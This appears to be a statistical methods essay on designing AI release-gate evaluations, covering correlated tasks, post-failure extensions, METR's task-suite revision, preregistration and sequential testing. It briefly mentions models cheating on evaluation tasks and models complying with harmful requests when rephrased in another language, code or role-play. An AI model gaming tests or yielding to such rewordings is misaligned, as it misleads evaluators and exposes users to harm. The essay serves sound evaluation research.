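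Repeated runs of the same task follow the same formula, with m as the number of runs. As m grows, the effective number of independent runs approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when language models each judged the same items ten times, each model's ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

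Grouping related tasks into families also makes a result with no failures more likely. Suppose a team uses 30 tasks in ten families of three, and the model either passes or fails each family as a whole. A model with a 10% failure rate then has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of no failures, compared with 4.2% for 30 independent tasks. Real correlations are weaker than this, and for them Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula is only an approximation. Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

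The effect can be large in existing benchmarks. Miller found that allowing for families tripled the standard error on DROP, which has several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which has the same math questions in several languages.

A team that needs 17 more tasks quickly may write variations of the ones it has. Variations of tasks the model passed behave much like reruns, so they raise the false-release rate more than new draws would. It is safer to draw new task families at random and count each family once. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a weighting between counting each family once and counting every task equally. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 20 counts about 4.5 times as much as a family of one. Its confidence intervals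 account for variation between families, tasks and attempts.

### New kinds of task change the target quantity

Suppose the model's true failure rate on the original kind of task is 12%, above the 10% limit. The team adds an equal number of tasks of another kind, on which the model's failure rate is 4%. The average over both kinds is 8%, so the model now meets the limit although it has not changed.

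The general formula for a mixture of k kinds is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

where each p is the model's failure rate on one kind of task and each w is that kind's share of the total. In this example, the average drops below 10% once the new kind makes up more than a quarter of the tasks:

(12% − 10%) / (12% − 4%) = 25%.

Ten easy tasks added to the original 29 are enough.

More data makes this problem worse. The table shows how often this model passes if the team fixes the number of tasks in advance and uses a 5% error limit.

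| Tasks | Failures allowed | Release with the original kind only | Release with half of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1 | 2.0% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 84 | about 0.01% | about 71% |
| 10,000 | 950 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The larger tests correctly show that the failure rate over the mixture is below 10%, but the gate was supposed to limit the failure rate on the original kind of task. Corrections for repeated looks do not help, because they limit how often a model with too high a failure rate passes by chance. Here, the model's failure rate over the tested tasks is low enough to pass.

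In the running example, extending the evaluation after a failure inflates the error rate, and using easier tasks for the extension inflates it further. A model with a 12% failure rate passes all of the first 29 tasks 2.5% of the time. Allowing 17 more tasks of the same kind after one failure raises its chance of release to 3.6%. If the model's failure rate on the 17 new tasks is only 4%, it passes all of them half the time, and its chance of release rises to 7.3%.

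Harder tasks have the opposite effect and can block a model that meets the original requirement. In tests of dangerous capabilities, these effects are reversed because completing a task counts as a failure. If a team adds attack tasks that are too hard for the model, the model's completion rate falls and it looks safer, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

It can be difficult to tell whether new tasks are of the same kind as the original ones, and matching them on a visible property such as subject or length may not be enough. NIST found that question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that software tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take half an hour,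 but that difficulty rises steadily with length for longer tasks.

### METR's revision of its task suite

METR's work on time horizons shows how much changing the tasks can matter. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks.

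METR wanted more precise estimates for the strongest models, which could already do most of the old tasks. The revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The added tasks came from an existing collection and had passed quality checks since the first version. METR removed or changed tasks mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat on them.

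METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, including these:

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, although the last one in the table fell just outside. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the intervals were wide enough to allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs. The estimated pace of progress since 2023 also increased, from a doubling of the time horizon every 165 days with the old suite to one every 131 days with the new suite.

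METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had updated the pool without rigid selection criteria. It considered the suite an improvement "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated." It also said the process had shown how important it is to define the distribution of tasks to be measured.

METR was revising a research measurement, not responding to a blocked release. It published the old and new estimates side by side and explained what it had changed. Because it had switched evaluation software at the same time, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the task changes. It attributed most of the shifts to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the software.

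A few tasks can change a result substantially. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about seven. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did especially well. A team that chooses tasks after seeing a result could unintentionally change the outcome by as much.

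### Keeping the target fixed

The most direct remedy is to define the pool of eligible tasks before testing and draw from it at random. The team can draw a longer list than it expects to need, run the first 29 tasks, and take any later ones from the list in order. Nobody then chooses tasks after seeing a result, and the added tasks measure the same failure rate as the first ones. Extending the test after a failure still inflates the error rate, so the team has to plan for that separately.

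If the pool contains several kinds of task, the team can fix the weight of each kind in advance. Suppose a gate gives equal weight to two kinds, and a model fails 16% of the first and 8% of the second. Its weighted failure rate is 12%. If the team tests 50 tasks of each kind and then adds 200 of the second, the expected share of failures among all 300 tasks is 9.3%, but the weighted rate is still 12%. The added tasks make the estimate for the second kind more precise without changing its weight. The confidence bound needs a different formula from the one for the 29-task plan, because the weighted rate is not a simple count of failures.

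The weights have to be based on something other than the result, such as how often users are expected to bring each kind of task. A gate that originally covered only one kind of task gives every other kind a weight of zero, so a team that gives another kind some weight after a failure is changing the requirement.

Reporting old and new tasks separately avoids having to choose weights, and it shows that the model with failure rates of 12% and 4% exceeds the limit on the original kind. A gate can also require the model to pass a separate test for each kind. This does not increase the false-release rate, because a model that exceeds the limit on one kind still has to pass that kind's test, however well it does on the others. It does produce more false blocks. A model with a 1% failure rate on both kinds passes two separate 29-task tests only 56% of the time, compared with 75% for one such test.

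### Widening the set for later decisions

Evaluators have good reason to add new kinds of task, because a narrow set can miss the risk the gate is meant to control. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts places no upper limit on the harm rate under another, unless evaluators know something about how the two are related. All the harm could come from a type of request that is rare in the test and common in use. A model may refuse a harmful request in its usual wording but comply when it is in another language, in code or part of a role-play.

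Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the tests represent real attacks. But it suggests that adding more prompts from the same two sets would leave much of the model's use untested.

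Task sets also become outdated as models improve. METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even its enlarged suite was nearly saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a further update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A suite limited to tasks with automatically checkable answers would have missed this weakness.

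A team can adopt a wider set of tasks without reversing an earlier decision. The blocked result stands under the old version of the gate, and the new version applies only to later candidates. Before testing the next candidate, the team writes down which risk each new kind of task represents, what weight or separate limit it gets, and whether the original kind keeps its own limit. It can also run earlier models on both versions, as METR did, to measure how much the change of tasks alone affects the results. It should do this soon, because METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Keeping the versions separate in published results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does, prevents readers from mistaking a change in the tasks for a change in the models.

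If new tasks reveal a danger that the original set missed, the team can use the results as a further reason to hold the model back, since an extra condition for release cannot raise the false-release rate. Good results on new tasks, however, cannot make up for the failure on the original ones. Submitting the unchanged model under the wider version of the evaluation would give it a second attempt, and if that version averages the old and new kinds of task together, it would also change the requirement the model has to meet.

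## Choosing the number of tasks and writing the plan

The best time to prevent an extension is before the first run, when the team decides how many tasks to use. A test with too few tasks blocks many good models, and each block gives the team a legitimate reason to ask for more data. The 29-task plan blocks a model with a true failure rate of 1% about one time in four, while the 46-task plan, which allows one failure, blocks it about one time in 13.

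The number of tasks depends on the requirement, how often a good model is expected to fail, and how much risk of each error the team accepts.

### From the requirement to the number of tasks

The requirement should depend on how much harm failures would cause. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, notes that a 1% error rate may be acceptable in an image classifier but catastrophic in a self-driving car.

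The team then estimates how often a good model fails, using earlier models or a pilot run on tasks that won't count towards the gate. An optimistic estimate makes the test smaller, but if the team plans for a 1% failure rate and its model fails 3% of tasks, the model has only a 60% chance of release under the 46-task plan, and the team is again under pressure to add tasks. Under the 29-task plan, a model has a 90% chance of release only if it fails less than about one task in 275.

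The two error limits depend on how much harm each error does. A false release exposes users to a model that fails too often, while a false block delays a good model and may send engineers looking for a fault that isn't there. Suppose a team with 46 tasks is deciding whether to allow one failure or none. Allowing none cuts the false-release rate from 4.8% to 0.8%, but it also lowers the chance that a model with a 1% failure rate passes from 92% to 63%. If 900 of 1,000 candidates have a 1% failure rate and the other 100 have a failure rate of exactly 10%, the stricter rule prevents about four false releases and causes about 263 false blocks. It is worth adopting only if a false release does more than about 66 times as much harm as a false block. A team might therefore use the stricter rule for a gate on serious harm but not for one on routine errors.

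Using more tasks reduces this trade-off. With 81 tasks and up to two failures allowed, the false-release rate is just under 1%, and a model that fails 1% of tasks still passes the evaluation 95% of the time.

Once the team has made these choices, a standard formula gives the approximate number of tasks. If a model fails a share p of tasks, its observed failure rate over n tasks has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Let p₀ be the limit and p₁ the failure rate of a good model. The cutoff for release has to be z_α standard deviations below p₀, so that few bad models get under it, and z_β standard deviations above p₁, so that most good models do. The gap between p₀ and p₁ must have room for both distances, so

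n = (z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)².

For a 5% error limit, z_α is 1.645. For a 90% chance of releasing a good model, z_β is 1.282, and for an 80% chance it is 0.842.

Suppose a good model fails 5% of tasks and the limit is 10%. The formula gives

(1.645 × 0.3 + 1.282 × 0.218)² / 0.05² = 239 tasks.

A model passes if its observed failure rate is at most 6.8%, which allows up to 16 failures in 239 tasks. The exact binomial calculation also gives 239 as the smallest number of tasks that works. The false-release rate is just under 5%, and a model with a true failure rate of 5% passes 90.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% under the 29-task plan.

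The table compares the formula with the smallest exact plan that gives a good model at least a 90% chance of release.

| Failure rate of a good model | Tasks by the formula | Smallest exact plan | Chance that the good model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 | 29 tasks, no failures | 97.1% |
| 1% | 48 | 46 tasks, 1 failure | 92.2% |
| 2% | 71 | 76 tasks, 3 failures | 93.4% |
| 3% | 104 | 103 tasks, 5 failures | 91.0% |
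| 5% | 239 | 239 tasks, 16 failures | 90.7% |

The formula is good enough for budgeting but less reliable when few failures are expected, so the team should use the exact calculation for the final plan. The number of tasks needed rises steeply as a good model's failure rate gets closer to the limit. For a model that fails 8% of tasks, the formula gives about 1,770 tasks.

### Rare harms and comparisons between models

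Stricter limits on the harm rate require much larger tests. With a limit of 1%, Kaur's requirement of 299 prompts with no harmful responses keeps the chance of a false release under 5%, but a model with half that harm rate would pass only 22% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,990 prompts.

If the gate requires a new model to be safer than its predecessor, both rates are uncertain, so the test has to be even larger. Kaur writes that safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power and a one-sided 5% limit takes about 3,680 prompts for each model. Small differences in ordinary performance also take many items to detect. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives a figure of 4,724 items to distinguish 85% accuracy from 87%. Running both models on the same tasks usually lowers these numbers, because differences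 in task difficulty largely cancel out.

Testing for the rarest harms takes more prompts than any team can afford. Kaur considers a test of 100,000 prompts that is meant to distinguish a high harm rate from one half as large. If the high rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test with no harmful responses cannot halve the odds that the model has the high rate. A team that calculates this in advance can instead spend its budget on a test that tries harder to elicit the harm. Kaur gives the example of an attack procedure that elicits harmful behavior 90% of the time from an unsafe model and 10% of the time from a safe one. One unsuccessful attack is as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response in a passive test where the two harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

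### Runs, related tasks and spare tasks

These task counts assume independent tasks. If the tasks come in families, the team multiplies the count by the design effect. The team also has to choose the number of runs per task. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) uses simulation to choose both the number of items and the number of responses per item for comparing two models, before evaluators collect more data.

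The pool has to be larger than the test, because evaluators also need tasks for trying out prompts and settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping those tasks entirely separate from the ones used for the reported result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. A team that needs 46 tasks for its gate would need a pool of roughly 150 to 230. The network adds that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than its share of the pool, so a team with a very large pool can reserve a larger share for the final evaluation.

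### Several gates at once

Developers often test a model for several risks and require it to pass every gate. As with separate tests for different kinds of task, this needs no correction for false releases. If passing any one of the gates is enough, the simplest way to make the necessary correction is to divide the error limit by the number of gates.

False blocks, however, add up. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent gates, it passes all ten only

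0.9¹⁰ = 35%

of the time. It fails exactly one of them 39% of the time, so a single failure is more likely than a clean sheet. If the results are positively correlated, as they may be when the same weakness affects several tests, the chance of passing all ten is usually higher.

This creates strong pressure to retest the gate that failed. The team sees nine passes and one narrow miss, and the miss is often just bad luck. If the team allows one fresh retest of every failed gate, a good model's chance of passing all ten rises from 35% to 90%. But a model that violates one requirement also gets a second attempt at the gate meant to stop it, which raises the limit on its chance of passing that gate from 5% to 9.75%.

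The team can get the same benefit without the retest by making each gate larger. To pass all ten independent gates 90% of the time, a good model needs about a 99% chance of passing each one. The table applies the plans from the running example to ten independent gates and a model with a 1% failure rate on each.

| Plan at each gate | Chance of passing one gate | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
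| 29 tasks, no failures | 74.7% | 5% |
| 46 tasks, 1 failure | 92.2% | 45% |
| 61 tasks, 2 failures | 97.7% | 79% |
| 76 tasks, 3 failures | 99.3% | 93% |

A team that runs 29 tasks at each of ten gates will almost always have a failure to explain, even with a good model.

### What the written plan has to settle

Choosing the right number of tasks does not protect the error limit if the team can still change other parts of the test after seeing the result. The written plan therefore has to settle every choice that could turn a blocked result into a release. For the running example, it could look like this:

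| Choice | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Task population and draw | A numbered list of all eligible tasks, shuffled before testing; the team takes tasks in order |
| Tasks and runs | 46 tasks, one run each |
| Exclusions | The team drops a task only if a reviewer who does not know the model's result finds it faulty, and replaces it with the next on the list |
| Scoring | One set of written criteria and one version of the automated judge for all tasks; the team repeats a run if the test software crashes, and counts any other unfinished run as a failure |
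| Decision limit | Release if the model fails at most one task |
| Permitted extensions | None |
| Default if the result is unclear | No release |
| Departures from the plan | A named person outside the development team approves them in writing, before seeing any results |

Exclusions can do more damage than an openly added batch of tasks. Suppose a team using the 29-task plan looks for faults only in tasks the model failed. After a single failure, it finds something wrong with the task, which is rarely hard, and replaces it with a new one. A model with a 10% failure rate then passes

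4.7% + 15.2% × 90% = 18.4%

of the time, compared with 7.2% when the team adds 17 tasks.

Some tasks are broken, and evaluators should look for them. The International Network advises reading transcripts, particularly those of failed runs, and considering whether to rerun the affected parts. This is a good way to find bugs, but when the result is used as a pass/fail gate, focusing on failed runs removes unfair failures and leaves undeserved passes in place. A reviewer who checks all the tasks without knowing the results avoids this bias.

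The default matters most when the result is disappointing. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a study of controlling AI models by altering their internal activity, shows how to commit to one. Before each paid experiment, its authors wrote down what they would do after every kind of result, including null and adverse ones. One of these rules later stopped a line of work and another blocked a launch, outcomes the authors say they would have preferred to avoid.

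### What current guidance covers

In PREP-Eval, evaluators set their goals, choose their methods and draft a project plan, then preregister the evaluation in a time-stamped repository. They can share the record publicly or only with selected reviewers. When they finish, they file a final report that explains any departures from the preregistered plan. The protocol covers much of the table above by having evaluators define success in terms of metrics and uncertainty, write a contingency plan for risks such as inconclusive findings, and check that the data follow the sampling strategy they chose in advance.

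PREP-Eval does not, however, include a stopping rule, a power calculation, or guidance on using results to decide whether to deploy a model. It allows evaluators to revise their analysis after a first look at the data if they document the change. A team could therefore follow every step and still add 17 tasks after a failed result.

The International Network's July 2026 guide for outside evaluators has a similar gap. Its advice on power analysis covers the number of tasks, and it asks evaluators to document each change they make while tuning a test. Under its demanding definition of preregistration, evaluators review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model for testing. But this definition appears only in the glossary, interpreting results is outside the guide's scope, and the guide sets no stopping rule.

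NIST released a draft of its guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. Princeton researchers discuss the draft's practices one by one in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They write that the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement because they show how consistent a model is. The draft also has practices on statistical analysis, sharing evaluation details and qualifying claims. Neither NIST's announcement nor the Princeton comment mentions stopping rules.

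*Evaluation Cards* asks about optional stopping, but only after the test, and leaves commitments made before a run to preregistration systems. PREP-Eval, which evaluators use beforehand, does not require them to address optional stopping. A team can close this gap by adding one line on permitted extensions to its PREP-Eval plan.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends publishing the full protocol and statistical analysis plan with their version history. For a release gate, that history would show whether the team wrote a rule before or after it saw the result.

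### Are fixed plans too rigid?

Evaluators often learn things during a test that they could not have known beforehand. For example, a task turns out to have two correct answers, or the model finds a way to cheat. A plan written weeks earlier can then require them to finish a test they know is flawed.

Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators can still depart from a preregistered plan if they explain the changes clearly, and that preregistration shows which decisions they made in advance and which they made later. They answer the complaint that planning takes too much work by saying that evaluators have to do most of this work anyway, and that doing it early can reveal a shortage of data before the team has paid for the experiment. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations.

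Documenting the reasons for a late change works well in research, where readers can give less weight to a result that depended on the change. It works less well for a release gate. If a team adds tasks after a failure and records why, the record helps anyone who reviews the decision, but it doesn't lower the false-release rate, because the team still chose to add tasks based on the result.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) shows how hard it can be to establish that an addition made after a failed result is legitimate. The researchers had registered 23 AI models and calculated a 97.5% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. They ran 12 models and found no effect in their main test. They then noticed that the calculation assumed all 23 models, and that running only 12 lowered the chance to 73%, below the minimum they had set. They added three models from the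 registered list and closed data collection under their rule. They argue that this was a legitimate repair because they did not use the estimated effect to choose which models to run, and they kept the registered conclusion that the evidence did not support their hypothesis.

Choosing from a registered list prevents the authors from picking favorable models, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed and repaired the shortfall after a positive result. The same question arises at a release gate. Suppose a team plans 46 tasks with one failure allowed but runs only 29 by mistake. If it always runs the missing 17 before deciding, its false-release rate is the planned 4.8%. If it releases the model when all 29 pass, and notices the mistake and runs the missing 17 only after a failure, the rate is 7.2%, the same as if it had planned 29 tasks and then extended the test.

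A team can stay flexible by making changes before anyone sees the results, or by giving the decision to someone who has not seen them. If a serious flaw emerges only after the team has seen the results, the default in the plan still applies, and the model stays blocked while the team designs a new test.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not suit very short timelines or routine evaluations with settled methods. They consider it most valuable when results are evidence in high-stakes decisions. A release gate can be both high-stakes and rushed, but a developer that reuses the gate for successive models can do most of the planning once. Each new model then needs only a fresh draw of tasks and a short list of changes.

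## Planning an extension in stages

A team can keep the option of an extension without exceeding its error limit if it makes the first test stricter before seeing any results. A first test of more than 29 tasks lets fewer bad models through, which leaves room under the limit for bad models that pass only after the team adds tasks.

### A two-stage plan for the running example

Suppose the first test has n₁ tasks. The team releases the model if it fails none of them. After exactly one failure, the team adds n₂ tasks and releases the model if it passes them all. Any other result blocks release. A model with a failure rate of exactly 10% then gets through with probability

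0.9^n₁ + (n₁ × 0.1 × 0.9^(n₁ − 1)) × 0.9^n₂.

The first term is the chance of a clean first test, and the second is the chance of one failure followed by a clean extension. With 35 tasks in the first test and 13 in the extension, this comes to

2.503% + 9.73% × 25.4% = 4.98%.

With only 12 added tasks, the total error rate would be 5.25%, so 13 is the shortest extension that stays within the limit. The plan splits the error limit almost equally between the two tests. A model with a 1% failure rate passes the first test 70.3% of the time and passes after the extension another 21.8% of the time, or about 92% in all.

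The team could choose other pairs. In each row of this table, the extension is as short as the error limit allows.

| First test | Added after one failure | False release | Release of a 1% model | Average tasks for a 1% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 38 | 4.99% | 89.7% | 37.3 |
| 30 | 28 | 4.98% | 90.9% | 36.3 |
| 33 | 17 | 4.98% | 91.9% | 37.1 |
| 35 | 13 | 4.98% | 92.2% | 38.2 |
| 40 | 6 | 4.97% | 92.3% | 41.6 |

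The team in the running example wanted to add 17 tasks after its one failure. It could have done so within its error limit if it had planned the extension in advance and started with 33 tasks instead of 29.

The next table compares the 35+13 plan with the fixed 46-task plan and the unplanned extension.

| Gate | False release | Release of a 1% model | Release of a 5% model | Average tasks for a 1% model | Most tasks |
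|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 tasks, one failure allowed | 4.8% | 92.2% | 32.3% | 46 | 46 |
| 35 tasks, 13 more after one failure | 4.98% | 92.2% | 32.3% | 38.2 | 48 |
| 29 tasks, 17 more after one failure (unplanned) | 7.2% | 93.2% | 37.0% | 32.7 | 46 |

The first two gates distinguish between models almost equally well. The staged plan needs 17% fewer tasks on average for a 1% model, but the team has to be ready to run 48. If tasks are quick to run and grade, the fixed plan is simpler and avoids disputes over an interim result. The staged plan makes more sense when each task takes hours of computing or expert grading.

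The calculation assumes that the same model takes the first 35 tasks and the 13 added ones. If developers see the first failure and retrain the model before the extension, the added tasks test a different model, and its clean results can't be combined with those from the first 35. The test also can't be extended beyond the plan. A model that fails one of the 13 added tasks stays blocked, because only 0.02 percentage points of the error limit remain.

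Planning the extension controls the error rate, but the reported failure rate is still biased. If the team pools all the tasks it ran, a model with a true failure rate of 1% has an average reported rate of 0.87%.

### Double sampling in factories

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed double sampling for inspecting manufactured goods in 1929, before most of the theory of optional stopping was developed. An inspector draws a first sample from a batch, accepts the batch if the sample has very few defects, and rejects it if there are many. If the number is in between, the inspector draws a second sample and decides on the combined count. The 35+13 plan is a double sampling plan under which a batch is accepted if there are no defects in the first sample, or at most one in the two samples combined.

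In batch inspection, the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch that is too bad, which corresponds to a false release, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one.

Double sampling was attractive because very good and very bad batches rarely needed a second sample. This reduced the average number of items checked, which matters a great deal in a factory that inspects thousands of batches. It matters less for an AI developer, who may use a release gate only a few times a year, unless the tasks are expensive.

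### Setting limits for several looks

Clinical trials need more than two looks, because investigators want to stop a trial early if a treatment clearly works. Group sequential designs, which statisticians developed for this purpose, extend double sampling to any planned number of looks. For a release gate, such a design works as follows:

1. Before testing, the team sets the maximum number of tasks and the number of looks.
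2. At each look, it calculates the p-value from all the results so far.
3. It releases the model if the p-value is at or below the limit for that look, called the nominal level.
4. Otherwise it continues to the next look, and it blocks the model if the last look does not lead to release.

The nominal significance level at each look has to be below 5%, but dividing the error limit by the number of looks would be stricter than necessary because successive looks share much of their data.

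Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses the same nominal level at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a different pattern in 1979. Early looks demand very strong evidence, and the limit relaxes as data accumulate. With K equally spaced looks, the score at look k has to reach

c × √(K/k),

where c is 1.678 for two looks and 1.751 for five. These are the nominal levels for a gate with a 5% error limit:

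| Look | Pocock, two looks | O'Brien–Fleming, two looks | Pocock, five looks | O'Brien–Fleming, five looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 0.88% | 1.69% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 3.04% | 4.67% | 1.69% | 0.28% |
| 3 | – | – | 1.69% | 1.19% |
| 4 | – | – | 1.69% | 2.51% |
| 5 | – | – | 1.69% | 4.00% |

The table applies to one-sided tests, like the release gate. Clinical papers usually quote levels for two-sided tests, which check for a difference in either direction. For those tests, Pocock's levels are 2.94% for two looks and 1.58% for five, and O'Brien and Fleming's levels for two looks are 0.52% and 4.80%.

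The 35+13 plan falls between the two designs. A first test with no failures has a p-value of 2.5%. A model that passes the extension has one failure in 48 tasks, which gives a p-value of 4.0% by the standard calculation.

Suppose a team plans a larger gate of up to 240 tasks, with a look after every 48. A model that passes all of the first 48 has a p-value of 0.64%. That is low enough for release under Pocock's limit, but under O'Brien and Fleming's the team has to continue to at least 96 tasks.

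Pocock's design therefore suits a gate where tasks are expensive, most candidates are much better than required, and release after a fairly small clean sample is acceptable. Its weakness is the strict limit at the last look. In the two-look version, a final p-value of 4% blocks the model, although it would have passed a fixed plan of the same size, and a team is likely to be tempted to extend again after such a result. The design also needs a larger maximum sample than a fixed plan to keep the same power. For a two-sided 5% test with 90% power, five looks raise the maximum by about 21% with Pocock's limits, but only about 3% with O'Brien and Fleming's.

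O'Brien and Fleming's design is the better default for a gate on serious harm. It allows early release only on overwhelming evidence, and its final threshold is almost as lenient as that of a test with a fixed number of tasks. However, it saves fewer tasks on good models.

Either design can also include early blocking, which statisticians call stopping for futility. This cannot raise the false-release rate, because it only removes chances to pass. In the 35+13 plan, for example, the team can stop as soon as a second task fails.

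Early stopping reduces the sample size less when results arrive slowly. *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation using gsDesign* (Anderson and Pedley, 2026) describes a trial that would need 290 patients with a fixed design. If 75 more patients join while investigators analyze the first half of the data, a two-look design still needs an average of 283 patients when the treatment works as well as planned, and 250 when it does not work at all. An AI team has a similar problem if it keeps running tasks while human graders score the earlier ones. It can avoid running unnecessary tasks by waiting for the scores before it starts the next stage.

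### When the timing of looks is uncertain

The original Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming designs fix the number and spacing of the looks. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that restriction in 1983 by introducing a spending function, α(t). The team plans a maximum number of tasks and chooses the function, which gives the total false-release probability allowed by the time a fraction t of the tasks is complete. The function rises from zero at t = 0 to the full error limit at t = 1.

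At the first look, the team sets the limit so that a borderline model passes with probability at most α(t₁). At the second look, the probability that a borderline model passes for the first time can be up to α(t₂) − α(t₁), plus any probability left unused at the first look. At the last look, the team can use whatever probability remains.

Suppose the maximum is 48 tasks and the spending function is 5% × t². If the first look comes after 35 tasks, the function allows a false-release rate of up to 2.66%. Releasing on zero failures has a rate of 2.50%, so it is allowed, and the rest of the 35+13 plan follows. If a software problem delays the look until task 38, the allowance rises to 3.13% and the rate for releasing on zero failures falls to 1.82%. If one failure then leads to ten more tasks, all of which the model must pass, the total false-release rate is 4.5%. If the look comes after 30 tasks,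 the allowance is 1.95%, but releasing on zero failures would have a rate of 4.24%, so the team has to continue testing even if the model has passed every task.

The shape of the function determines how strict the early looks are. Anderson and Pedley use αt^3.275, which closely matches O'Brien and Fleming's limits for two looks. With their 2.5% error limit, the function allows an error rate of only 0.26% at the halfway point.

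Error spending suits a gate where looks follow a fixed schedule, such as a weekly review meeting, and nobody knows in advance how many tasks will be complete at each one. The guarantee holds only if the timing of the looks doesn't depend on the results, and this condition is easy to break. If someone watches the scores and calls a review after a run of good ones, the false-release rate can exceed the limit.

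### Changing the size of the second stage

Even a trial planned in stages can turn out to be too small. In Anderson and Pedley's example, the trial has 80% power if the treatment effect is 0.33, but only 63% if it is 0.27. At the halfway point, the investigators may want a larger second stage than they planned.

The conditional error function shows how far they can go. For each possible first-stage result, it gives the probability that a borderline model would still end up released if the team followed the original plan. In the 35+13 plan it has three values:

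- After no failures it is 100%, because the team releases the model.
- After one failure it is 0.9¹³, or 25.4%.
- After two or more failures it is zero.

The team may replace the rest of the plan with any other test whose false-release rate, on the new tasks alone, does not exceed that value. A borderline model is then no more likely to pass than under the original plan, so the overall false-release rate stays within 4.98%. The rule comes from work on two-stage trials by Peter Bauer, Michael Proschan, Sally Hunsberger and others.

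After one failure in the first 35 tasks, the team could run 26 new tasks and allow one failure. A borderline model passes this test 25.1% of the time, just under the permitted 25.4%. A model with a 1% failure rate passes it 97.2% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the original 13 tasks. The team could also run 38 new tasks and allow two failures. It can choose a plan after seeing the first result but must do so before running any new tasks.

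For larger tests with approximately normal scores, trial statisticians often use a weighted version of the same idea. They calculate a separate score for each stage and combine the scores using the weights from the original plan, even if the second stage has grown. Suppose a team planned 100 tasks in each stage but runs 300 in the second. The stages still have equal weight, so each task in the second stage counts only about 58% as much as one in the first. Anderson and Pedley explain that keeping the planned weights guarantees the original error limit. The method's main drawback is that equally informative tasks count differently.

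### The promising zone

In some cases the team can enlarge the second stage and then analyze all the data without weights or corrections. Joshua Chen, David DeMets and Gordon Lan showed in 2004 that this does not raise the error rate if conditional power is at least 50% at the interim analysis. Conditional power is the probability that the final result will pass if the trend so far continues.

The reason is simple for a test with one planned decision at the end. Let z be the score at the interim look, t the fraction of planned tasks completed, and b the score needed to pass. If the trend continues, the expected final score is z/√t, so conditional power is at least 50% when

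z ≥ b√t.

A borderline model with such a score is ahead of where it needs to be only by luck, and that luck is less likely to last over more tasks. A model that is truly better than the limit benefits from the extra data because its advantage keeps growing.

Suppose the team plans 200 tasks, needs a final score of 1.645 to pass, and checks the results after 100. The interim score must then be at least 1.16 to allow an extension. If it is 1.3, running 300 more tasks instead of 100 lowers a borderline model's chance of passing from 15.2% to 12.5%. If the model's true performance matches its interim result, the extension raises its chance from 61% to 86%. But if the interim score is only 0.8, the same extension raises a borderline model's chance from 6.3% to 7.5%.

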